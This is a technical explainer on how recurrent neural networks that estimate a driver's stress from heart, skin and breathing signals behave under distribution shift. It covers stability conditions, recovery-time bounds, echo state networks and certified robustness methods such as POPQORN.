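# Robustness of neural networks for physiological time series in cars under distribution shift

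## Neural networks that read a driver's body signals

Physiological driver monitoring estimates a driver's or passenger's condition, such as stress, drowsiness or readiness to take the wheel, from heartbeat, pulse, skin conductance and breathing. Engineers often make this estimate with a neural network, a model whose numerical weights they fit to labelled examples. A network that fits those examples well may still be wrong on signals that look different. A loose electrode, an unfamiliar driver, a hot cabin or a rough road can all produce signals unlike the training data, a difference researchers call a distribution shift. A network is robust to the extent that its estimates stay correct despite the shift.

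### Why a car would estimate its driver's state

Much of the safety argument for reading a driver's body signals comes from partial automation. On the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) 0-to-5 scale, a Level 3 car does all the driving within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which its makers designed the function, but may ask the driver to take over at short notice. *Driver state detection and recognition in conditional automated driving* (Wu, Nartey and colleagues, 2026), a review of 85 studies, reports that drivers busy with something else need about six seconds on average to regain control, and also cites averages between 3.25 and 3.63 seconds. Either way, there is little time to check the driver's condition after the request, so the car has to assess it beforehand.

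Stress impairs driving, so it is a concern at any level of automation. *Machine Learning Based Prediction of Future Stress Events in a Driving Scenario* (Clark, Nath and Thapliyal, 2021) proposed a car that responds to expected stress by playing music or withholding non-essential information. An automated car could also change how it drives.

The harm a wrong estimate can do depends on how the car uses it. If the car uses it only to choose music, an error is harmless. *Towards Functional Safety Compliance of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bacciu, Carta and colleagues, 2021) describes the dangerous case, in which the network fails to recognise that a driver is tired, distracted or drunk, the car leaves that driver in control, and an accident follows. Each false alarm about a fit driver does less harm, but enough of them give the driver a reason to switch the system off.

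### The signals and where a cabin can pick them up

The electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical signal. The intervals between its peaks give the heart rate and the heart rate variability, which is how much those intervals differ from beat to beat. Photoplethysmography (PPG) measures the pulse by shining light into the skin and detecting how much returns, which changes with blood volume. Electrodermal activity (EDA) is the skin's electrical conductance, which rises when the sweat glands become active. The EDA signal combines a slowly changing level with short peaks that follow arousal. Respiration sensors track the rate and depth of breathing.

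None of these signals is specific to stress. Avramidis, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *Tracking Driving Stressors through Multimodal Physiological Monitoring* that a faster and less variable heartbeat accompanies fatigue and mental load as well as stress. They recorded drivers in a simulator under good conditions, with electrodes on the chest and palm, an optical sensor on a fingertip, and belts around the chest and abdomen, at 2,000 samples a second. Participants kept the hand with the sensors still and steered with the other.

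*A Comprehensive Review of Unobtrusive Biosensing in Intelligent Vehicles* (Maleki Varnosfaderani, Shaikh and Forouzanfar, 2025) surveys unobtrusive sensors for measuring a driver's body signals, each with its own failure modes. Electrodes on the steering wheel pick up an ECG only while both hands hold it. In one cited study of 19 people, such electrodes gave reliable recordings for about 46% of the driving time. Electrodes in the seat can sense the heart through clothing. PPG sensors and EDA electrodes can be built into the wheel or a wristband, but the EDA electrodes need bare skin. Breathing sensors can be placed in the belt or the seat, and radar can detect breathing and heartbeat without contact.

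Leonhardt, Leicht and Teichmann (2018), in *Unobtrusive Vital Sign Monitoring in Automotive Environments*, pointed out that many unobtrusive techniques measure mechanical displacement of the body. A moving car also displaces the body constantly. In a test with only three people, included in the survey by Maleki Varnosfaderani and colleagues, a seat-mounted radar had heart-rate errors as low as 1.82% in a stationary car, compared with 13% in a moving one.

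Cameras only partly avoid the vibration problem, and they also depend on light. In *PhysDrive*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) recorded 48 drivers on real roads in Guzangzhou with a colour camera, a near-infrared camera and a radar, at different times of day and on surfaces from new asphalt to potholes. They chose those conditions because each sensor has a different weakness: changing light affects the colour camera, the near-infrared camera picks up only a faint pulse signal, and vibration disturbs the radar.

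### Windows and labels

Engineers cut the recording of a drive into windows, and the model makes one prediction for each window. Avramidis and colleagues used 20-second windows and started a new one every second. Clark and colleagues used 100-second windows that overlapped by 50 seconds. Short windows capture quick reactions but hold little information about slow processes such as breathing. Long windows blur brief reactions and delay the estimate.

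Sampling rates also matter. Puertas-Ramirez, Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals*, tested four drivers on public highways with a wristband that records the pulse wave at 64 samples per second and skin conductance at 4. They resampled all signals to 4 samples per second, which is ample for skin conductance but coarse for the pulse wave, because it leaves four samples per beat at a heart rate of 60 beats per minute.

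Overlapping windows can also make test results misleading. The same researchers used 30-second windows that began three seconds apart, so neighbouring windows shared 27 seconds of signal. They then assigned windows at random to training and test sets, which put near-copies of training examples in the test set. Accuracy measured this way is a poor guide to performance on a new drive, and an even poorer guide to performance on a new driver. A subject-independent test, which uses only people whose data were not used in training, avoids this particular problem.

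Labels are harder to get right than windows because no instrument measures stress directly. Researchers mostly label the driving situation and assume that the driver's body responded accordingly. Clark and colleagues used recordings from a fixed route through Boston and labelled rest as low stress, highway driving as medium and city driving as high. They concede that weather or other drivers can change a person's stress on the same road. Avramidis and colleagues staged stressors, including a delivery van that kept stopping, dense fog and a sudden crash. They also warn that their labels record exposure to a stressor and could reflect general arousal or task demands.

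In their study, the stress label was confounded with elapsed time. All 31 participants drove freely first, then met the stressors, then had a calm recovery drive. Any signal that rises over time would separate the first phase from the second even without stress, and skin conductance does rise as the skin under the electrode absorbs moisture. Their classifier, an ensemble of decision trees, separated the stressor phase from free driving with an AUROC of 0.768 when they scaled each person's signals against the first minute of free driving. (AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random stressed window above a random calm one; guessing gives 0.5.) But it separated the recovery drive from free driving even better, at 0.803, although the recovery drive contained no stressors.

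A fairer test compared windows shortly after an event with other windows from the same stressful phase, and the score fell to 0.587. Scaling against the whole recording raised it to 0.661, which the study reports as its drift-controlled result. A car could not scale signals this way during a drive, because it would need signals from later in the drive. It could use the first minute or an earlier practice drive as a baseline, but these gave 0.587 and 0.554, and the confidence interval for the lower score includes chance. These results are for decision trees in a simulator. However, elapsed time is confounded with stress in the recordings and labels, so a recurrent network trained on them could learn to confuse the two just as easily.

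### The recurrent network

Decision trees work on summary features such as the mean heart rate of a window. A recurrent neural network (RNN) takes in the measurements one time step after another and carries a memory forward. In its simplest form it consists of two equations:

h(t) = tanh(W_in x(t) + W_h h(t−1))

y(t) = W_out h(t)

Here x(t) is the list of measurements at step t, such as skin conductance and heart rate. The hidden state h(t) is a longer list of numbers, often 64 or more, that summarizes the measurements so far. The matrix W_in weights the new measurements, W_h weights the previous hidden state, and the function tanh maps each resulting sum into the range from −1 to 1. W_out then turns the hidden state into the output y(t), such as one score for "stressed" and one for "calm". The equations leave out the constant terms that a working network adds. Because each hidden state is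 computed from the one before, a reading from the start of a window can still affect the output at its end.

During training, an algorithm works backwards through the time steps to find how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all three matrices. The simple network has trouble retaining information over many steps, because the information passes through W_h and tanh at each one and usually fades.

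The long short-term memory network (LSTM) retains earlier information by adding a second store, the cell state, and three gates. A gate is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the current input and the previous hidden state and uses to scale other values. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate how much new information is added, and the output gate how much of the cell state passes to the hidden state. Because the network adds new content to the old instead of replacing all of it, a rise in skin conductance can still affect the cell state many steps later. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has two gates and no separate cell state. One gate blends the old state with a proposed new one, and the other sets how much of the old state goes into the proposal.

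A variant, the echo state network, keeps W_in and W_h at their initial, mostly random values and fits only W_out. In *TEACHING*, Bacciu, Akarmazyan and colleagues (2021) favour it for cars because it trains very fast and suits devices with little memory and power.

### Estimating the present and forecasting the next minute

The same network can be used for classification or forecasting. Classification assigns the current window of signals to a state, such as "stressed", while forecasting predicts a future value, which would let the car act before the stress sets in.

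Clark and colleagues tried to forecast stress up to a minute ahead. Their model, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), used features from the last two to five windows of a road section to predict the next section's stress label. It averaged 94% accuracy when tested on each driver in turn after training on the other six. That figure is hard to interpret, partly because each driver contributed only a handful of cases. The study kept only the last few windows before each change of road and dropped the rest periods as targets. One driver's score for the lower-stress class varied between 0 and 0.67 depending on the number of input windows. The model was also predicting the next type of road on a route that everyone drove in the same order.

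*Predicting upcoming values of stress while driving* combined current stress with driving behaviour and the shape of the road ahead, using more than 220 drives by four drivers. Forecasts for the next minute correlated with the later values at 0.99 for a single driver and 0.92 across drivers. High correlations are easy to reach when a quantity changes slowly, because repeating the present value gives a close forecast. Forecasts are most useful when stress starts to rise or fall, and an average over whole drives mostly hides how accurate they are at those moments.

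### Three kinds of distribution shift

In the training data, the body signals in a window, x, follow a distribution P(x), and each possible correct answer, y, has a probability P(y|x) given those signals. Either distribution can change once the car is on the road.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between the inputs and the driver's state stays the same. For example, a network might be trained on drives in light traffic and then used mostly in rush hour. High heart rates become common, including some that were rare in the training data, but a given pattern still indicates the same state. More training data with high heart rates would help.

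Under concept shift, the correct output for the same input changes. Drivers sweat in hot weather, so a skin conductance level that indicated stress in April reflects heat in July. A change of driver can have the same effect, since a heart rate of 85 beats a minute may be restful for one person and a sign of strain for another. Concept shift can also occur within a single drive, as it did in the simulator study when the skin under the electrode became moist. More data does not solve the problem unless the network also receives an input that distinguishes these cases, such as the cabin temperature or the driver's own resting values.

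Class frequencies can also change, so that each state looks as it did before but occurs more or less often. In the highway study by Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues, the "low" level of awareness made up 36% of one driver's windows and 20% of another's. Such a shift can make a detector's alarms much less reliable, even when the detector and the drivers' bodily responses stay the same. For example, if a detector catches 90% of stressed windows and wrongly flags 10% of calm ones, one in ten of its alarms is false on a dataset that is half stress, but about two in three are false on a commute where 5% of windows are stressful.

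Real disturbances usually fall into more than one category. A potholed road shakes the sensor, so its readings reflect the heart's activity less accurately, and it may also annoy the driver. The categories are still worth distinguishing because a remedy for one can be useless or harmful against another.

### The TEACHING use case

The EU-funded TEACHING project (2020–2023), coordinated by the University of Pisa, designed a system in which all of these shifts can occur. In *Safety and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Bacciu, Carta and colleagues describe a self-driving car with a relaxed and a sport driving style. The relaxed style needs no human help. The sport style may be available only to a passenger who is awake, alert and unstressed, and who could take the wheel in an emergency.

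The system is a loop of four parts. The passenger reacts to the speed, the traffic and the temperature, and sensors measure the reaction through skin conductance and heart rate. A recurrent network, the stress predictor, converts these signals into a running series of stress estimates. A style module, also a neural network, combines the estimates with data about the car and its surroundings and decides whether to change the driving style. The driving system carries out the decision by speeding the car up or slowing it down, and the passenger reacts to the change.

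Errors are harder to contain when a car uses stress estimates to adjust its driving style than when it only displays a warning. Some passengers find fast driving stressful and others lose patience with slow driving, so the style module has to learn each person's preference from the stress estimates. If the predictor mistakes a warm cabin for stress, the module may learn to avoid whichever style was in use at the time. The feedback loop also causes distribution shift, because the signals the car receives depend on its own earlier decisions, unlike signals recorded without such a loop.

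A mistaken stress estimate used only for comfort leaves the passenger more stressed than necessary. The risk is greater when the estimate decides whether the sport style is available, because an estimate that is too low can leave the car relying on someone unable to help. Bacciu and colleagues compare the person the car relies on to an airline passenger beside the emergency exit, whom the crew must be able to count on. The project therefore gave the stress predictor a safety classification, proposed a fallback to the relaxed style, and tried out a method for measuring how much input error such a network tolerates.

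*AI-as-a-Service Toolkit for Human-Centered Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (De Caro, Bano and colleagues, 2022) describes a working demonstrator in simulation. It measured skin conductance at two fingers of a person watching a simulated ride and fed the signal to an echo state network that estimated stress. A second module, which learned by trial and error, chose among three driving profiles (conservative, normal and aggressive) that differ in settings such as top speed and acceleration. The stress network had been trained on WESAD, a public dataset of wearable recordings from a laboratory, so the simulated car was a new setting for it. The demonstrator showed that the parts can run together, but De Caro and colleagues reported no figures for how accurate the stress estimates were or whether the ride became less stressful. A later study by the same team, *Prediction of Driver's Stress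 Affection in Autonomous Driving Simulations* (De Caro, 2023), found that an echo state network could detect reactions to stressful events during simulated rides, on a private dataset. The project's coordinator, Davide Bacciu, regards use in real cars as a medium- to long-term aspiration because of the regulatory and technical hurdles, according to *Developing AI that takes human needs into account*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's service for research results.

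## How an input error travels through a recurrent network

In a recurrent network, a single faulty reading can distort predictions even after the sensor has returned to normal, because the error persists in the hidden state. The recurrent weights largely determine how long the distortion lasts and how big it gets. They also determine how much of the earlier drive can influence a prediction, so engineers cannot simply choose the weights that clear errors fastest.

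### A spike and an offset in one unit

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a network with one sensor and one unit, whose hidden state is a single number:

h(t) = tanh(w_in x(t) + w h(t−1))

For small values of z, tanh(z) almost equals z, so the unit adds the weighted reading to w times its previous state. Suppose a loose electrode makes one reading too high by d while all the others are correct. The hidden state is then wrong by w_in d at that step, and each later step multiplies the error by w. The error falls below 1% of its initial size in 7 steps if w = 0.5 and in 90 steps if w = 0.95. At 4 samples a second, the rate in the highway study by Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues, 7 steps take about 2 seconds and 90 steps take about 22.

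A constant offset, such as a skin sensor that reads too high for the whole drive, does more damage. It adds a new error of w_in d at every step, before the earlier ones have faded:

w_in d (1 + w + w² + w³ + …) = w_in d / (1 − w)

The factor 1/(1 − w) is 2 for w = 0.5 and 20 for w = 0.95, and the error lasts as long as the offset does.

A lasting rise in the driver's skin conductance builds up in a recurrent unit in the same way as a constant sensor offset. Long memory amplifies slow changes, which helps a network detect gradually rising stress, but the unit cannot distinguish a slow change in the driver from one in the sensor. Engineers could feed in the differences between successive readings, so that a constant offset appears only as a spike when it begins, but this would also remove the slow level of skin conductance.

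The near-linear calculation no longer holds for larger errors, because tanh flattens out. With w = 0.95 and no other input, an offset that adds 0.01 per step settles at an error of about 0.17 rather than 0.20, and one that adds 0.1 settles at about 0.56 rather than 2. The flattening limits the error but also makes the unit less sensitive. At an error of 0.56, a further small, lasting change in the input has only about a tenth of the effect it would have without the offset. A large offset can therefore hide real stress as well as produce false signs of it.

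Some driver monitors reset the hidden state at the start of each window, so an error can affect only the predictions from windows that contain it. When windows overlap, however, one error can affect several predictions. If a network used the 20-second windows of Avramidis and colleagues and started a new one every second, one bad reading would be in the input for 20 successive predictions.

Resetting also introduces an error, because the network starts from a different state than continuous operation would have produced. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, estimated how strongly small changes in the inputs and the initial state could affect the last output of 100 simple recurrent networks that predicted the water levels of three tanks. The sensitivity was highest for very short sequences and levelled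 off after about ten steps. In the worst case they found for a long sequence, the inputs differed only near the end. These networks had short memories partly because the training loss penalised large recurrent weights.

### Errors in a network with many units

In a larger network, the matrix W_h replaces the single weight w. The spectral norm of W_h is the largest factor by which it can lengthen an error vector in one multiplication. Its spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, gives the error's rate of growth or decay over many multiplications.

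The two can differ widely. For example, if two units each retain half of their own state and the second also feeds into the first with a weight of 2, the spectral radius is 0.5, the same as for the single unit with w = 0.5. But an error of 1 in the second unit causes an error of 2 in the first after one step. The error in the first unit is still 2 after the second step and doesn't fall below 0.01 until step 13.

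If the spectral norm is below 1, errors shrink at every step for any input, because the slope of tanh never exceeds 1. A spectral radius below 1 does not guarantee this, and according to *Error Bounds and Periodic-Point Approximation in Autonomous Echo State Networks* (2026), it is generally neither necessary nor sufficient for the effect of the initial state to vanish. The slope of tanh varies between units and steps, so the matrix that multiplies the errors also changes from step to step.

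With larger weights, an error may never disappear. A single unit with w = 2 and no input settles near +0.96 or −0.96, depending on where it starts. A strong enough spike can push it from one value to the other, where it stays after the sensor recovers. The hidden state remains between −1 and 1 even then, so a bounded state is not evidence that a network recovers.

### Incremental input-to-state stability

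Control engineers have a formal property that rules out such permanent effects. Incremental input-to-state stability, or δISS, compares two runs of the same network, for instance one on a clean signal and one on a disturbed signal. A network has the property if the difference between the runs always satisfies

‖s₁(t) − s₂(t)‖ ≤ β(‖s₁(0) − s₂(0)‖, t) + γ(largest ‖x₁ − x₂‖ so far)

Here s is the network's internal state, which in an LSTM consists of the hidden state and the cell state, and the double bars mean the length of a vector. The function β shrinks to zero over time, so any difference in the starting states dies out. The function γ is zero when the inputs are identical and grows with the largest difference between them.

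For a spike, we can apply the inequality from the moment the reading returns to normal. The inputs are identical from then on, so only the β term remains, and it shrinks over time. An offset keeps the γ term above zero for as long as the offset lasts.

Plain input-to-state stability is weaker because it limits the size of the state in a single run but does not ensure that two runs on the same input converge. In *Chaos-Free Networks are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks*, De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026) show that a gated network has the weaker property for any weights, but is guaranteed to have the stronger one only if a number ρ, calculated from the weights, is below 1. In that case β is ρ^t times the initial difference, and γ is the largest input difference times a constant divided by 1 − ρ, as in the one-unit result with ρ in place of w. When they trained such networks without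 a stability penalty, ρ was consistently not below 1. This does not prove that the networks are unstable, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

### A limit on recovery time

δISS guarantees that a network recovers eventually, but a car needs to know how soon. Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, defined recovery time as the interval between the end of a disturbance and the moment from which the output stays within a chosen tolerance of its undisturbed value. They then derived an upper limit on it for LSTMs that depends only on the weights, the tolerance and the permitted range of inputs.

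Errors in an LSTM can affect the gates as well as the stored values. For example, a wrong hidden state may close the forget gate and erase part of the cell state. To account for this, Yoshihara and colleagues consider worst cases, first calculating how far each gate can open. If f, i and g are the largest possible values of the forget gate, the input gate and the new content, the cell state cannot exceed i g / (1 − f). This bound comes from the same kind of sum as the offset in the single unit.

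These limits define a 2×2 matrix A whose entries bound how much an error in the cell state or the hidden state at one step can contribute to the errors at the next. If the spectral radius ρ(A) is below 1, the LSTM is δISS. With several layers, each layer needs its own matrix that meets this condition. A spectral radius below 1 is sufficient for A, although it is not for W_h, because the same matrix A, which has no negative entries, bounds the errors at every step.

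To bound the recovery time, they assume that the disturbance has moved the state from one end of its possible range to the other, and count the steps until the bound on the output error falls below the tolerance. They also sharpen the result by repeating the calculation. The first calculation assumes that the hidden state could be as large as 1, but it yields a smaller bound on that state. Using the smaller bound in the next calculation tightens the bounds on the gates and lowers ρ(A).

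The first test used 20 LSTMs with random weights, one memory cell each, and a constant input interrupted by a single spike. Twenty rounds of refinement lowered ρ(A) by 32% on average. Some networks had failed the condition before refinement, but all 20 met it afterwards, and the calculated recovery times moved closer to the measured ones. Refinement achieved much less in a second test, on LSTMs with 22 cells trained to predict the water levels of two connected tanks.

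### Training for fast recovery

Engineers can also shorten the recovery time during training. For a network with one layer, Yoshihara and colleagues used the loss

loss = prediction error + λ · max(ρ(A) − 1 + ε, 0)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and ε the required margin. The penalty vanishes once ρ(A) is no larger than 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1 the target is 0.9, and an error that shrinks at this rate reaches 1% of its size in 44 steps. With ε = 0.5 it takes 7. As they raised ε from 0.1 to 0.5 in the two-tank test, recovery times tended to fall and prediction errors tended to rise.

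In a further comparison, they set ε to 0.05 and also trained networks on data with random pulses added to the readings, which is a more common way to prepare a network for disturbances. The recovery times and largest errors below are for pulses of about ten steps in both level readings. The tank levels range from 0 to 10.

| Training | Mean prediction error | Recovery time after a pulse of 1 | Largest error, pulse of 1 | Largest error, pulse of 9 |
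|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.007 | 21.31 | 0.03 | 1.23 |
| Random pulses of up to 10 | 0.012 | 4.49 | 0.26 | 5.88 |
| Stability penalty | 0.010 | 0.86 | 0.21 | 2.80 |

The network with the penalty recovered about 25 times faster than the standard network, but its largest error after the small pulse was seven times as large. The error was probably larger because a network with less memory depends more on the current reading, even when that reading is wrong. The better choice for a driver monitor depends on how the car uses the estimates. If a single high estimate of stress is enough to trigger a response, the peak error matters most. If the car averages its estimates over a minute, a short, high peak may do less harm than a small error that persists.

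The same experiment shows that the theoretical guarantee is conservative. The guaranteed recovery time for the penalised network was 19.32, around 20 times the measured time. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because the guarantee also covers disturbances that the tests did not include. The standard network had a ρ(A) of about 150 billion and therefore no guarantee, yet it recovered from all three pulses in the test. A manufacturer that made the condition a requirement would reject some networks that recover well in practice.

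Neither test involved body signals. Water levels follow a simple physical law, and the network receives fresh measurements of them at every step. A network that estimates stress gets no such direct measurement and probably depends more on what happened earlier, so shortening its memory could reduce accuracy more than it did with the tanks.

### What a shorter memory costs

The penalty directly limits useful memory. ρ(A) cannot be smaller than f, the largest value the forget gate can take, so a target of 0.9 means the LSTM must discard at least a tenth of each stored value at every step. At 4 samples a second, the influence of an earlier state shrinks to about 1% within 11 seconds. That may be long enough to register a startle response in skin conductance, but it is too short to compare a driver's present level with the level ten minutes earlier.

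A single unit that retained half of its state over a minute would need a weight of about 0.997, and a constant offset would then build up to roughly 350 times its single-step effect. Engineers can avoid part of this buildup by storing the slow information outside the network, for example by supplying the driver's average over the past few minutes as an extra input, although a sensor fault would still affect that average.

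Yoshihara and colleagues expect prediction accuracy and the quality of the recovery estimate to fall as tasks depend more on long memory. Part of this loss comes from worst-case reasoning. Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, derived comparable conditions for GRUs. Engineers can check these conditions after training or impose them during it, but *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) describes them as conservative because they rest on worst-case bounds. *Recurrent neural network-based robust control systems with regional properties* (2025) notes that imposing such conditions can exclude the weights that describe a system accurately.

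Some loss of memory would remain even with a perfect stability condition. Miller and Hardt (2018) showed in *Stable Recurrent Models* that a feed-forward network, which has no hidden state and receives only a limited stretch of recent inputs, can approximate any stable recurrent network.

De Carli and colleagues tried to make a network stable by changing its design instead of adding a penalty to training. The gates of its first layer depend only on the current input, so an error in the hidden state cannot affect them. This makes the network δISS for any weights. On a simulated chemical reactor, its fit was 95.6%, compared with 96.5% for an LSTM trained with a stability penalty. A fit of 100% is a perfect prediction, and 0% is no better than always predicting the average. The network is certain to recover, but its forget gate can be arbitrarily close to 1, so the design sets no limit on how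 long recovery takes. The small loss in fit is less surprising given such a weak guarantee.

Fast recovery does not help with a lasting shift, because recovery time is measured from when the input returns to normal. That does not happen if the driver is new or the cabin stays hot, and under concept shift there may be no faulty reading to recover from. δISS still limits how far a lasting input difference can move the state, and a smaller ρ tightens that limit. But δISS compares the network's responses to two signals and does not show that either response is correct. A network that did not use its sensor readings would recover instantly from every fault, but its output could still be wrong.

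### Reservoir computing

The TEACHING demonstrator estimated stress with an echo state network, a type of network that engineers can design to be stable before training. They scale the random weights of its fixed recurrent part, called the reservoir, once. Training then adjusts only the output layer, so it cannot undo a stability property that the reservoir had at the start. Partly for this reason, Bacciu and colleagues suggested this approach, known as reservoir computing, for driver monitoring in their work on functional safety.

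Designers want a reservoir to have the echo state property, which means that runs from different initial states converge when given the same input, so the state eventually depends only on the input history. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics and Computational Principles of Echo State Networks*, analyse how input errors affect such a reservoir. If two input signals become identical, the difference between the two reservoir states shrinks exponentially. If the signals continue to differ by a small amount, the states may also continue to differ, but only by a limited distance. The first case corresponds to the spike and the second to the offset, now in a reservoir of any size. Singh and colleagues assume that a spectral radius below 1 is enough to give a tanh reservoir the echo state property. However, their proof uses a distance measure chosen to suit the matrix, and tanh may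 increase distances under that measure.

Scaling the recurrent weights to a spectral norm below 1 guarantees the echo state property. *Edge of stability echo state networks* (2023) explains that this strict condition favours recent inputs, so designers commonly set the spectral radius close to 1 instead to preserve more memory. They still have to trade memory against recovery from input errors, but they make that choice before training.

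Many reservoirs have a second setting, the leaking rate α, which controls how fast the state changes:

h(t) = (1 − α) h(t−1) + α tanh(W_in x(t) + W_h h(t−1))

With α set to 0.1, the single unit with w = 0.5 retains 95% of an error at each step. A spike therefore takes 90 steps to fade, although it enters at a tenth of its former strength. A constant offset settles at 2 w_in d, as it did without the leak. The designer can thus lengthen the memory without increasing the final effect of an offset, but a genuine lasting change isn't amplified any further either. None of these settings limits the output weights, and large output weights can turn a small error in the reservoir into a large error in the stress estimate.

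Fixed recurrent weights need not reduce accuracy much. Bacciu, Di Sarli and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Reservoir and Recurrent Neural Networks for Human State and Activity Recognition*, compared four types of network with the same number of trainable weights on WESAD, where the task was to distinguish a neutral state, stress, amusement and meditation. The echo state network reached 94.96% accuracy, the simple recurrent network 94.62%, the LSTM 95.48% and the GRU 98.13%. The test set had only 95 windows, so the gap between the echo state network and the LSTM is half a window. Each window lasted about three seconds, too short to show how much a limited memory reduces accuracy. The researchers describe dividing the windows into training and test sets but do not mention separating them by person, so the figures may be too high for a driver the network has not seen.

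The benchmark did not require the reservoirs to be stable. Its search allowed spectral radii from 0.5 to 1.5 and chose the settings that performed best on validation data. A reservoir that met the strict stability condition might have scored lower.

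## Certified limits on the effect of small input errors

Stability conditions such as δISS limit how far an input error can move a network's state. But a driver monitor usually acts on a class such as "stressed" or "calm", so an error that doesn't change the class does no harm. For a given recording, researchers can sometimes prove that no input error up to a certain size changes the class. They call such a proof a robustness certificate. Unlike recovery time, which describes what happens after an error has ended, a certificate covers the window that contains the error.

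### What a certificate proves

Suppose a network classifies a recorded window as "stressed". A certificate with perturbation radius ε proves that the network still classifies the window as "stressed" if the readings at each step change by at most ε. The changes can follow any pattern, including a constant offset, a single spike or noise that changes sign at every step. The largest ε for which the proof succeeds is the window's certified radius.

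Because the proof covers the most damaging pattern of input errors, it is stricter than a test with random noise. Random errors partly cancel and rarely push every reading in the worst direction, so a network can usually tolerate random noise larger than its certified radius.

A radius means little unless the norm and the scaling of the signals are also given. Under the maximum norm, a radius of ε allows each reading to be wrong by up to ε. Under the Euclidean norm, ε limits the combined error of all sensors at one step. Some methods instead apply the Euclidean norm to the whole window, so a constant offset adds to the total error at every step. In a window of 80 steps (20 seconds at 4 samples a second), a radius of 0.1 then covers a constant offset of only 0.011 in one sensor.

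A certificate guarantees that small input errors will not change the network's classification, but the classification itself may be wrong. If the network mistakes a calm driver for a stressed one and that result is certified, it will make the same mistake when the input contains small errors.

The smallest error that changes the class is usually larger than the certified radius. Researchers can find an upper bound on it with an attack, an algorithm that searches for a small change that alters the class. If an attack succeeds with an error of 0.3 and the certified radius is 0.02, the smallest such error lies between the two. Finding it exactly is NP-hard even for simple feed-forward networks, which means that no known algorithm does so quickly in every case. Most methods for recurrent networks therefore compute a radius that is safe but smaller than it could be.

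### How POPQORN computes a certified radius

Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, introduced the first method that computes guaranteed radii for recurrent networks, including LSTMs and GRUs. A network with one unit and two time steps is enough to show how it works. Let the input weight be 1, the recurrent weight 0.8, the initial state 0 and both recorded readings 0.5:

h(1) = tanh(x(1))

h(2) = tanh(x(2) + 0.8 h(1))

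Without errors, h(1) is 0.462 and h(2) is 0.701. To test ε = 0.1, we let each reading vary between 0.4 and 0.6.

We first bound the input to each tanh. At the first step, this input is the reading, so h(1) lies between tanh(0.4) = 0.380 and tanh(0.6) = 0.537. At the second step, the input is at least 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.380 = 0.704 and at most 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.537 = 1.030, so h(2) lies between 0.607 and 0.774.

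These limits are exact for a single unit with positive weights, because h(2) reaches them when both readings are at their lowest or both at their highest. They can be far too wide when an output combines several units. Suppose a second unit has the same weights and the output is the difference between the two units. The output is always 0, but the separate limits allow a difference of up to 0.774 − 0.607 = 0.167.

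POPQORN reduces this problem by enclosing tanh between two straight lines over the range it has found. Between 0.704 and 1.030, tanh bends downwards, so a line through its two end points stays below the curve and a tangent stays above it. Writing s for the sum inside the second tanh, we get

0.512 s + 0.246 ≤ h(2) ≤ 0.510 s + 0.257

The next step carries these lines back through time. We replace s with x(2) + 0.8 h(1) and enclose h(1) between two lines of its own, which leaves bounds that depend only on the readings:

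0.512 x(2) + 0.322 x(1) + 0.273 ≤ h(2) ≤ 0.510 x(2) + 0.321 x(1) + 0.285

Where a weight is negative, the upper and lower lines swap places. For readings between 0.4 and 0.6, the resulting range is 0.607 to 0.784, slightly wider than before. But for the two identical units, the readings now almost cancel, and the largest possible difference drops from 0.167 to 0.011.

The size of each reading's factor in the bounds shows how much that reading matters. The first reading has a smaller factor than the second because its effect passes through the recurrent weight and another tanh. Even with many sensors and steps, the worst error is easy to find because the bounds are linear. Under the maximum norm, the upper limit is the upper line's value for the recorded window plus ε times the sum of the factors' absolute values.

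The method then certifies the window only if the lowest possible score of the predicted class is at least as high as the highest possible score of every other class. If our small network reports "stressed" whenever h(2) is above 0.6, the lower limit of 0.607 certifies the window at ε = 0.1.

Finally, POPQORN searches for the largest ε for which the proof succeeds. At ε = 0.2, the lower limit falls to 0.488 and the proof fails, so the method tries values in between and arrives at about 0.106. It must recompute the ranges and lines for each value.

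LSTMs take much more work to certify because their gates multiply quantities that both depend on the input. Each product forms a curved surface, which POPQORN encloses between two planes found by numerical optimization. On a server with 16 graphics processors, Ko and colleagues needed about four hours to certify 1,000 samples with 4 steps each, and a day for samples with 14 steps.

POPQORN also assumes that the initial hidden state is known. This suits a monitor that resets its state at the start of each window. In a monitor that runs continuously, an earlier sensor error may already have distorted the state when the window begins, and a standard certificate does not cover that distortion. Engineers could treat the initial state as another uncertain input, but this would reduce the certified radius.

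### Why long windows are hard to certify

Ko and colleagues tested simple recurrent networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by feeding in each image in slices. The table gives averages under the maximum norm. The last column shows the size of the successful attacks divided by the certified radius.

| Time steps | Units | Certified radius | Successful attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
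| 4 | 32 | 0.0190 | 0.2561 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.0219 | 0.2957 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 128 | 0.0243 | 0.3537 | 14.6 |
| 7 | 32 | 0.0131 | 0.2424 | 18.5 |
| 14 | 32 | 0.0083 | 0.2891 | 34.8 |
| 14 | 64 | 0.0087 | 0.3267 | 37.6 |

With 32 units, lengthening the sequences from 4 to 14 steps cut the certified radius by more than half, but the errors found by the attacks did not get any smaller. The bounds had probably become looser, rather than the networks much easier to fool, although the attacks may also have missed smaller errors in the longer sequences.

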